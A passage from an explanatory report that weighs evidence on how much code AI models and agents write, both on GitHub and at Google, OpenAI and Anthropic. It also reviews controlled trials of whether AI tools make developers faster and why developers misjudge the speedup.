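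The team ran the classifier on more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers on GitHub. A classifier that makes mistakes will get the overall share wrong, so they corrected for its error rates. Let *t* be the fraction of AI functions that it correctly flags, *f* the fraction of human functions that it wrongly flags, and *y* the true share of AI functions. The fraction of all functions that it flags is then

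*d* = *ty* + *f*(1 − *y*), which rearranges to *y* = (*d* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

If a classifier caught 90% of AI functions, wrongly flagged 10% of human ones and flagged 33% of everything on GitHub, the true share would be 23/80, or about 29%. (These rates are invented for the example.)

The correction works only if the classifier makes mistakes on GitHub at the same rates as on the test functions, which is doubtful. The AI examples came from three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, working from plain descriptions. Code from other companies' models, or code that a developer has reworked, probably looks less like these examples, which would lower the estimate. The classifier could also mistake human code for AI code if the developer has picked up AI's style or just writes more modern Python than people did in 2018, which would raise the estimate. The team tried to limit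 this second problem by adding human functions from later years.

The study counts only functions in which a commit changed more than 80% of the lines, so it excludes small edits such as one-word fixes, whether a person or AI made them. It also covers only one programming language and only code on GitHub. The team sampled developers in several countries, but the 29% figure applies only to those who list a US location. The Complexity Science Hub rounds the result up to around a third of "all newly written software functions" in the US, which goes well beyond what the team measured.

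### Traces that agents leave in public code

Unlike completion tools, agents often leave visible marks. Claude Code can add itself as co-author of a commit, and many projects contain an instruction file for agents, such as CLAUDE.md. Robbes and colleagues compiled almost 200 such signs for 63 tools and searched 128,018 public GitHub projects for them. They checked about 400 flagged items of each type by hand, and at most about 1% were clear mistakes.

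In February 2026, between 22% and 29% of the projects showed signs of coding agents. The share was 15–19% in mid-October 2025, according to the team's companion paper, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). The projects aren't typical of GitHub, because the team included only active ones with at least 10 stars (users' bookmarks), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code.

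The share is much higher in new projects. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), by the same team, examined 12,794 projects created after late August 2025. By early April 2026, 72–76% of them showed signs of agents, compared with 26–33% of the older projects. The lower figure counts 7,680 projects with agent files and 1,510 with marks only in their commits. The higher figure allows for agent use that left no marks in commits, because only 73% of projects with agent files also had marked commits. If the same rate holds for projects without agent files, about 2,060 of those used agents, which raises the total to 76%.

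Even the higher figure could be too low, since developers who keep no agent files may also be more likely to switch off the marks. But the sample probably pushes the figure up. Agents make it easier for a project to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines within a few months, so slower projects written by hand are more likely to be left out, as Robbes and colleagues acknowledge. Many of the new projects are AI tools, and one developer created more projects with agent traces than Microsoft did.

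Finding an agent in a project doesn't show how much of the code it wrote. When the team compared projects by programming language, the median share of commits with AI marks was close to 30% in new projects and 10% in older ones. These figures understate AI's share of lines because AI-assisted commits were larger. In older projects, the median AI-assisted commit added 30 lines and the median human one added 10. If those medians were averages, AI would account for 25% of the added lines in a project with AI marks on 10% of its commits.

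The commits counted as human in new projects also look suspicious. Their median size was 29 lines, nearly three times that in older projects. Robbes and colleagues find it implausible that people suddenly started writing so much more at once, and think many of these commits are unmarked agent work. Squash merging, which combines all of a pull request's commits into one, can cause the opposite error. If an agent helped with any part of the pull request, the researchers may count the whole combined commit as AI-assisted.

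The largest count so far, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026), gives the lowest share. It searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories (projects' stored files and history). Among 315,426 projects with at least one commit marked as AI's work, such commits rose from 1.6% of all non-bot commits in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. This share pools all commits, so a few huge projects with little AI use can pull it down, whereas the median that Robbes and colleagues use gives each project the same weight.

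Khosravani and Mockus also show how much a search can miss. They found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to late 2025, but searching only for its own user account would have turned up 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. The rest carried just a note in the commit message. Pull requests and commits give almost opposite pictures of which agents are popular:

| Agent | Pull requests | Commits |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
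| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |

The two columns come from different datasets covering somewhat different months, but that can't explain gaps this large. Codex and Cursor mostly work through pull requests, and squash merging then removes their names from the commit record. Claude Code usually commits directly. Counting only commits therefore misses nearly all of Codex's work, and counting only pull requests misses most of Claude Code's.

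Whether a study counts pull requests or commits also affects what agents appear to be used for. Devin, an agent from the company Cognition, produces both. New features made up 45% of its classified pull requests but 21% of its commits, while repairs made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits.

So agents made at least 6.7% of the commits in those projects. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 42% that developers report, because the survey covers all tools, including those that leave no traces, and dates from a few months later, when agents had spread further. The survey also covers code written for work, most of which employers keep private. Outside researchers can't search that code for traces, so the only counts come from the companies themselves.

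## How AI companies use their own coding tools

The companies that build AI report some of the highest shares of AI-written code. In 2026, executives said AI wrote 75% of new code at Google, about 80% at OpenAI and more than 90% at Anthropic, while developers in general told JetBrains that agents wrote a little under half of their code. The companies measure this share differently, and some executives didn't say what they were counting. Internal surveys and usage records from Anthropic and OpenAI show that by late 2026, agents wrote most of the code there, but people still chose the goals and often stepped in on longer tasks.

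### Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on an earnings call in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, according to Fortune (2024). The share was 50% by autumn 2025, and in April 2026 Pichai (2026) put it at 75% in *Cloud Next '26*. Human developers review this code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Tech4Gamers' *CEO Of Google Announces That AI Now Generates 75% Of Its New Code* (2026) notes that Google's finance chief gave a figure of about 50% in February 2026, but this was probably the autumn figure repeated, so the rise to 75% may have been less sudden than it looks.

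A rise from 50% to 75% in the share of Google's code written by AI doesn't by itself show whether the company is producing more code. If developers kept writing the same amount by hand, AI's output tripled. If the total amount of code stayed the same, AI's output rose by half and developers wrote half as much by hand. Some of the AI-written code may also come from models other than Google's own Gemini, since The Decoder mentions a report that some staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, may use Claude Code.

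Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella said in 2025 that AI had written 20 to 30% of the code in some of the company's projects, so the share across all of Microsoft could have been lower. Meta's target for 2026 is for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. Even if every engineer wrote the same amount, Meta could hit that target with AI involved in only about 49% of its code (65% of 75%).

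Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at a conference in spring 2026 that AI was writing about 80% of the company's code. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) considers whether this means that AI wrote 80% of the lines OpenAI's engineers committed, or that it played some part in 80% of the coding, including code that people later revised. Brockman added that "it's hard to know what percent is not", which fits the second reading better. He has also said that around December 2025 models went from handling roughly 20% of typical engineering tasks to roughly 80%. That is an estimate of what the models can do, so it doesn't confirm his figure for OpenAI's code.

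### Anthropic's 80% and 90%

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said on a podcast that Claude Code wrote "90 plus percent" of the company's code, Business Today (2026) reported in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share at more than 80% for the same month. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the 90% estimate includes scripts and experimental code, which an engineer might run once and throw away, while the 80% figure covers only lines merged to production. The 80% figure is also a cautious estimate, because Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote, and some of the remaining lines come from other programs that generate code automatically.

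When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it said Claude had made more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The company also disclosed that its engineers contributed, on average, more than 45 times as much code per day from July to September as in 2024.

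Together, those two numbers suggest that Claude's share is well above 90%. Call the code that an average engineer contributed per day in 2024 one unit. Claude wrote very little of that, because its share of merged code was still in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The average engineer now contributes 45 units. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of them, engineers would be producing the other 4.5 units without Claude, more than four times as much as in 2024, which is hard to believe. If they typed as much as they used to, Claude's share would be 44 out of 45, or about 98%. The gap between 90% and 98% could be automatically generated code, or Claude's work that Anthropic failed to trace.

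The 45-fold figure is far higher than the 8-fold increase that Anthropic reported for the second quarter of 2026. The two may not be comparable, because the earlier figure describes the "typical" engineer, while the later one is an average, which a few people running large numbers of agents could pull up. Even so, the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at customer prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September, and in April it overtook the company's monthly personnel costs, excluding pay in stock. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that even the 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

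Claude reviews code changes at Anthropic, but a person still approves them, according to Fortune (2026). Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, told the magazine that a team of Claude instances catches "pretty much every bug". But when Anthropic tested automated review on its own past changes, it found that the review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had already got past the company's engineers, so they were probably harder to spot than most. If engineers merge eight times as much code, they also have eight times as much to approve, and Anthropic acknowledges that human review has become a bottleneck.

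### Amodei's 90% forecast

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He said it might be writing essentially all code within twelve months, although programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. He didn't limit the forecast to Anthropic.

About seven months later, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. Headlines such as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* left out that qualification. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines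 that Anthropic merged, based partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff. Redwood thought that counting every script that was of any use would bring the share closer to 90%.

| Date | Who gave the figure | AI's share of Anthropic's code | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" | Code written at Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Redwood Research | About 50% | Merged lines |
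| May 2026 | Rao | "90 plus percent" | "Our code" |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Lines merged to production |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's stock-market filing | Over 90% | Contributions, undefined |

Amodei's forecast was wrong about the timing, even for Anthropic alone. When the six months ended in September 2025, AI was writing about half of Anthropic's merged code. Its share probably reached 90% between spring and September 2026, 12 to 18 months after Amodei spoke. Redwood had expected this to take 9 to 15 months. Among programmers in general, agents were still writing far less than 90% of the code in mid-2026.

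Amodei's forecast was much closer to the trend at Anthropic, where Claude's share of merged lines of code rose from the low single digits to more than 80% in about 15 months. Some individuals had reached 100% by January 2026, within the twelve months he had forecast. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Cherny said that month that he hadn't written any code for more than two months. But Cherny is the head of Claude Code, so he is very far from a typical programmer.

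### Anthropic's survey of its own engineers

Anthropic's *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) looks at what staff did with Claude, beyond how much code it wrote. The company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It also analyzed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. The numbers are old, since Claude's best models at the time were Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the study describes in unusual detail how people divided their work with an AI.

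Respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* reported using Claude in 59% of their work on average, up from 28% a year earlier. The survey asked what percentage of their work "involved" Claude or other AI tools, so the 59% can include work in which AI played only a small part. The same is true of JetBrains' figure for tasks that agents helped with.

More than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean without any checking, and others to mean with only a quick look. In interviews, people said they delegated work that was easy to check, self-contained or boring, and kept high-level design for themselves. They also avoided delegating work that depended on knowledge in their own heads, because explaining it to Claude could take longer than doing the work themselves.

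The respondents estimated that Claude raised their productivity by 50%, compared with 20% a year earlier. They reported spending slightly less time on each kind of task and producing considerably more. Some spent more time, usually because they had to clean up Claude's code or work out what it did. As supporting evidence, Anthropic cites a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer per day when its engineers adopted Claude Code, though that count doesn't reflect how large or useful each one was.

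About 27% of the work done with Claude wouldn't have happened otherwise. Much of it was extra documentation and tests, small tools, dashboards, and experiments that weren't worth doing by hand. This makes the 50% gain harder to interpret. If Claude was involved in 59% of the work, and 27% of that was new, about 16% of all the work was new. If an engineer's output rose from 100 units to 150, 24 of the 150 would be new work and 126 would be the kind of work they did before, a gain of 26%. Around half of the 50% gain may therefore have come from jobs that nobody had thought worth the time, though this assumes that the survey's percentages apply to output, which is uncertain. Some of those jobs may still have been valuable, since an extra test can catch a serious bug.

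The transcripts show agents working for longer on their own. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input in a session rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, while the average number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Unlike these counts, the survey depends on respondents' memory and enthusiasm, and Anthropic lists the problems with it. Half of the respondents answered a general post on the company's messaging system, so people with strong feelings about Claude were more likely to take part. Respondents also gave their names to an employer that sells the product, and had to recall how they had worked a year before.

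Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as with no AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so new side projects shouldn't have inflated the answers. Anthropic still believes the true figure was somewhat lower, because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

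By 2026 the extra work could also be very large. In April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so the time saved is much less than four years, but Anthropic's customers now see far fewer of those errors.

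### Codex inside OpenAI

About 98% of OpenAI employees used Codex by June 2026, up from roughly 40% in August 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). Johnston and colleagues found that Codex also produced 99.8% of the output tokens that staff generated with Codex and ChatGPT together. That percentage covers only those two products, so it doesn't mean that AI wrote 99.8% of the company's code.

At OpenAI, the average engineer had moved more than half of their AI use to Codex by December 2025, and lawyers, recruiters and finance staff reached that point around April 2026, according to the company's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). These later groups switched faster, partly because OpenAI ran training sessions and promoted Codex across the company. Among researchers, median output tokens were 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025.

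OpenAI's staff also use Codex differently from its customers. In one week in June, 67.4% of business users never had more than one agent working at a time, compared with 10.7% of OpenAI's employees. More than a quarter of the employees had five or more running at once at some point that week. Johnston and colleagues say that OpenAI isn't a typical organization, because its staff have no usage limits, know the models well and share tips with one another, and many of them work on systems closely related to the ones they are using.

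In its September 2026 report, OpenAI measured the running time of its researchers' agents in eight-hour workdays. Before June, the agents ran for fewer hours in total than the researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The figure reached 5.7 per researcher by October, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on a second study. By then, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. Like token totals, agent-workdays measure use, not results.

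OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher's daily use in October was worth $2,400 at customer prices, up from more than $600 in mid-August. The top tenth of users reached $23,000 or more. These prices don't show what the computing cost OpenAI, and researchers who don't pay for tokens have little reason to limit their use.

OpenAI also estimates how often agents finish research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, and was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. If researchers delegate harder tasks as the models improve, the overall success rate rises more slowly than the models' ability.

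AI can write around 80% of a company's code even though agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they attempt alone. When an agent fails, people correct it or give it a better instruction, and the agent still writes the code. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to intervene at least once, according to Fortune (2026). The company said people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra credited most of the core ideas to people, although one said Codex had suggested important ones.

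### How far to trust these figures

AI companies benefit from reporting high figures. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published its "more than 90%" figure in a document meant for investors. OpenAI was raising large sums when Brockman gave a figure of 80%. TechSpot describes the announcements from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others as a "bragging-rights fight". Han-Chung Lee, a machine learning engineer quoted by The Next Web, argues that companies produce rosy internal numbers to hit adoption targets that nobody outside can audit. If managers use a target like Meta's in performance reviews, engineers have a reason to send even a one-word fix through an agent, which raises AI's share of the code without saving any time. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, but Redwood suggests that some Anthropic staff may use Claude as much as possible to learn what it can do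 and to test the product.

Some of the evidence is more reliable than a remark on stage. Investors can sue a company over false statements in a stock-market filing, so Anthropic had good reason to check its numbers. Redwood had asked Anthropic to publish the share in an official document and explain exactly how it was measured. The filing gives the share but not that explanation. The companies have also published unflattering results about their products, such as the 25% success rate on code for running models and the low share of work that Anthropic's engineers could hand over to AI in 2025.

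Staff at these companies have the newest models and the most practice with them, so they notice changes in what agents can do before most other people. When OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Those are large sacrifices, though the question was hypothetical and the respondents had unlimited free tokens, which most programmers don't have.

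Outsiders can check a little of this because OpenAI develops Codex in public. Epoch AI, a research organization, looked at pull requests from 41 core contributors to the project. It asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to produce each one without AI, took the middle estimate, and added up the hours for each person on each day they worked. The total exceeded 24 hours on 2% of those days in the second quarter of 2025, though that was only two days out of 101, and on 1% in the last quarter of that year. The share rose to 5.1% in the first quarter of 2026, soon after the improvement that Brockman dates to December, and to 8.2% in the second.

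Epoch treats these hours as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The AI judges' estimates also varied, and for the median pull request the highest was 2.5 times the lowest. Contributors may have done other work on OpenAI's private code on the same days, which Epoch couldn't count. Even in the second quarter of 2026, the work done on three-quarters of the days was estimated at less than 12 hours without AI.

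## Whether AI makes individual developers faster

Most developers in 2026 probably work faster with AI than without it, but nobody has reliably measured by how much. Controlled studies have found effects ranging from tasks taking 19% longer with AI to tasks taking less than half the time. The studies tested different tools on different kinds of work, and developers often misjudged how much AI had helped them.

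### Trials of code completion

The most widely quoted speed figure comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). In May and June 2022, the researchers hired 95 freelance programmers to write the same simple web server in JavaScript. They gave about half, chosen at random, GitHub Copilot, which was then only a completion tool. Pay ranged from $20 to $160 depending on speed, and timing stopped when the program passed 12 tests that all the participants could see.

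The programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, so Copilot cut the time by 55.8%. That means they worked more than twice as fast, though people usually quote the result as "55.8% faster". The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 21% to 89%. The averages cover only the 35 people in each group who finished.

Writing a short program nearly from scratch is close to an ideal task for a completion tool. Nobody had to find which file contained a bug, as the developer on the booking site did, or fit new code into a system that other people had built.

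Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer tested Copilot on everyday work by giving it to a randomly chosen group of their developers before the rest. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Kevin Cui of Princeton and colleagues, combined the data on 4,867 developers and found that those with Copilot completed 26% more tasks. Results varied between the companies, and the combined figure has a standard error of about 10 points, so anything from roughly 6% to 46% would fit the data. The companies designed and ran the experiments themselves, according to MIT's Sloan business school.

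Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that AI can raise counts like these without more work getting done. For example, developers might start splitting one change into two pull requests. Their trial avoided this problem by fixing the list of tasks before anyone knew which ones would involve AI.

### METR's 2025 trial

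Becker and Rush ran the trial at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. From February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on large open-source projects that they already helped to maintain. On average, they had spent five years on their project, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Becker and Rush then randomly chose, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI on each task.

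The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks they had to work without generative AI. METR paid them $150 an hour. They usually recorded their screens, and they reported how long each task took, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to the AI group were slightly harder, judging by the forecasts. The 19% estimate adjusts for this.

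The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that would take two hours without AI, they expected to need about 1 hour 31 minutes with it, thought they had needed 1 hour 36, and actually needed 2 hours 23. Economists predicted a 39% cut and machine learning researchers 38%, so both groups were further off than the developers. The developers were fairly good at estimating in general, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts for individual tasks and the real times.

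The screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They were idle more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers knew more about. For example, a developer who has maintained a booking site for five years already knows which file counts the nights, so an AI that finds the file saves them no time.

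The slowdown probably didn't come from cheating or from using an unfamiliar editor. The researchers found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings, and developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as the rest. But the study had only 16 participants, and their situation was unusual. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

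### Developers who won't work without AI

In August 2025 METR started a second experiment with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the ten returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the 47 new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

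METR measures speedup as the change in how long a task takes, so a negative number means less time. The "speedup of -18%" in its post means that tasks took 18% less time, while the 2025 result of +19% means that they took 19% longer.

METR calls the new data "only very weak evidence" of how much developers had sped up, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

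Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI saves 10 minutes on seven of them and an hour on the other three, so it saves 25% of the time overall. If the developer keeps those three out of the study, the measured saving will be only 10%. The measured saving will also tend to be too low if the keenest AI users don't take part.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup.

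*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to estimate how much the missing tasks and developers affect the measured speedup. METR's data gives a speedup of about 6% overall, which rises to 20% under assumptions that deliberately favor AI.

Developers' refusal to work without AI shows that they value it, but doesn't prove that it makes them faster. Many developers in the 2025 trial kept using Cursor afterwards even though it had slowed them down, and some said that working with AI took less effort.

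### Agents in 2026

Most of the evidence on 2026 agents comes from workplaces where developers chose whether to use them. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), who work at Microsoft, studied tens of thousands of its engineers in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*. In early 2026 the company was rolling out Claude Code and Copilot CLI, Copilot's command-line agent.

Engineers who used either tool in the week of January 5 went on to merge 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated that baseline from engineers who never adopted the tools. As a check, they ran the same analysis as if the tools had arrived in October 2025, and it correctly found no clear effect. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, which isn't a clear decline. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their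 editors, so the 24% is what agents added to older AI tools.

Compared with weeks when they didn't use an agent, the same engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used one on three days, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more. This doesn't show that daily use causes a 50% gain, because engineers probably open the tool more often when they have a lot of code to write, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues warn that those weeks may also contain easier tasks. The estimate that compares adopters with non-adopters is more reliable, though the two groups may still differ in ways the check didn't catch.

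Gains may also take months to build up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that had told its developers to double their output. Developers' pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and doubled only after roughly nine months of use. If that pattern is common, short experiments miss most of the benefit. But the developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it, so AI may not explain the whole increase. The extra pull requests also soon exceeded what colleagues could review.

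A natural experiment from June 2026 found little sign that better models explain some of the growth. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers on GitHub who lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days because of a US export control directive. Most of their work moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability. The developers opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out and 5.2 after it returned. The share merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5, a difference that could easily be chance.

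The merge rate was a poor test of the model, though. More than 90% of these developers' pull requests were already being merged, so a better model couldn't raise that share much. In a sample that Hua checked, developers had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves. Fable 5 had also been out for only three days when the directive took effect, and after it came back, only 27% of the group's pull requests named it. Developers may also have used it for harder jobs. Hua also looked at several ordinary model upgrades in 2026. Developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week afterward than those who didn't, but this difference was also too small to distinguish from zero. These results are good evidence that one model upgrade doesn't transform a developer's weekly output, but they don't show how much developers gain from having AI at all.

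*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), one of the most careful randomised trials of agents, had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some worked with an agent that edited their code, and others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users finished faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about how their own code worked. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, the agent users did little better than the others. Timing only the first version of a program can therefore overstate the time saved if someone later has to change it by hand. The trial tested only students, and its agent ran on GPT-4.1, already an old model by 2026.

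A trial that ended in August 2026 could provide more evidence about professionals. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, a registered study at a large Indian IT company, gave the company's employees programming tasks on an internal application. It randomly assigned them to no AI, a weaker AI or a stronger one, and graded the code with tests they couldn't see. Because everyone did the same tasks, developers couldn't hold back the ones AI would help with most. The registration describes the design but not the results.

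### Why developers overestimate the speedup

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked the question. METR expected this gap, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do.

Suppose a developer works 40 hours a week. With AI, the usual week's work takes 30 hours, and the developer spends the other 10 building a dashboard that would have taken 50 hours by hand. Without AI, all of this would have taken 90 hours, so the developer seems to be 2.25 times as fast. But if the dashboard is only as useful as four hours of ordinary work, the week's output is worth 44 hours, a gain of 10%.

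Anthropic's engineers reported extra work of this kind in 2025, as did respondents in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' token use. The case study asked how much time respondents had gained or lost from their own tools, so the answers also leave out time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material.

The same problem affects estimates that don't rely on anyone's memory. A METR researcher had an AI judge read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of the organization's staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimates implied that those tasks would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long. METR (2026) treats this as a soft upper bound and expects the true productivity gain to be substantially lower.

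METR's survey may also have attracted enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have corrected for a known bias, or overcorrected. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

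But changing tasks can't explain the gap in the 2025 trial, because its tasks were fixed in advance. Nate Rush told Davison, in *Does AI really make coding faster?*, that the study "does not fully speak to" why the gap exists. People may judge speed partly by how pleasant or easy the work was. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026) observed 22 developers at the software company SAP and found that how productive they felt depended on the quality of the AI's output.

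Developers can be satisfied with an AI tool without thinking it saves them much time. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at the bank BNY Mellon and found that 86% were satisfied with Copilot, but about 60% thought it saved them less than an hour a week. Satisfaction and perceived time savings were only weakly related.

Self-reports can also be too low. In the 2022 web server experiment, the programmers guessed that Copilot had raised their productivity by 35%, but it had more than doubled their speed. Each had written the program only once, so they had nothing to compare it with.

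### Why the studies disagree

Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined 14 productivity studies published between 2022 and 2025. Because some studies measured time and others counted commits or lines, they converted every result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between the groups divided by the usual spread within a group. The overall effect was *g* = 0.33 (interval 0.09 to 0.58). If results follow a bell curve, the average programmer with AI did better than about 63% of those without it. Across ten studies of learning, they found no reliable effect on exam results (*g* = 0.14, interval −0.18 to 0.47).

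The effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, but 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, neither of which was statistically distinguishable from zero. Laboratory tasks are usually short and need little knowledge of existing code. Studies with a lower risk of bias also found smaller effects, 0.08 compared with 0.50, though that difference could be due to chance.

Michels and colleagues conjecture that AI saves time on new code but that the gain shrinks or reverses on large, established projects, and they suggest this explains most of the disagreement. That fits the contrast between the 2022 web server study and METR's 2025 trial, but nobody has designed a study to test it. METR's follow-up doesn't support it. The new recruits' projects included smaller and newer ones, but these developers gained less from AI than the ten returning developers did. Both estimates are very uncertain,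 and the missing tasks could have affected the two groups differently.

The evidence is mixed on whether less experienced developers gain more from AI. They gained more from Copilot in both the web server experiment and the three company trials. At Microsoft, agents helped junior engineers and senior managers more than mid-level engineers. Mid-level engineers still merged about 21% more pull requests when they used an agent three days a week. The gain looked largest for people in their first year at the company, but some of them were probably still learning the job and would have sped up anyway. In the meta-analysis, differences between students and experienced developers weren't statistically significant.

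The biggest open question is how much newer tools have changed AI's effect on developers' speed. Maier and colleagues added studies to their analysis in order of publication and found that the overall effect stayed about the same, even as models improved rapidly. They suggest that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. But an average of old and new results changes slowly. If 15 results averaged 0.30 and a new one came in at 0.90, the average would rise only to about 0.34. The studies they analyzed also end in 2025 and tested Copilot more often than any other tool.

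## Why more code has not meant equally more software

Companies that adopt coding agents produce 20 to 30% more code, but the largest study of them found no clear rise in the number of fixes and features they complete. Writing code is only part of developing software, and the extra code slows down some of the other parts, especially code review.

### Amdahl's law

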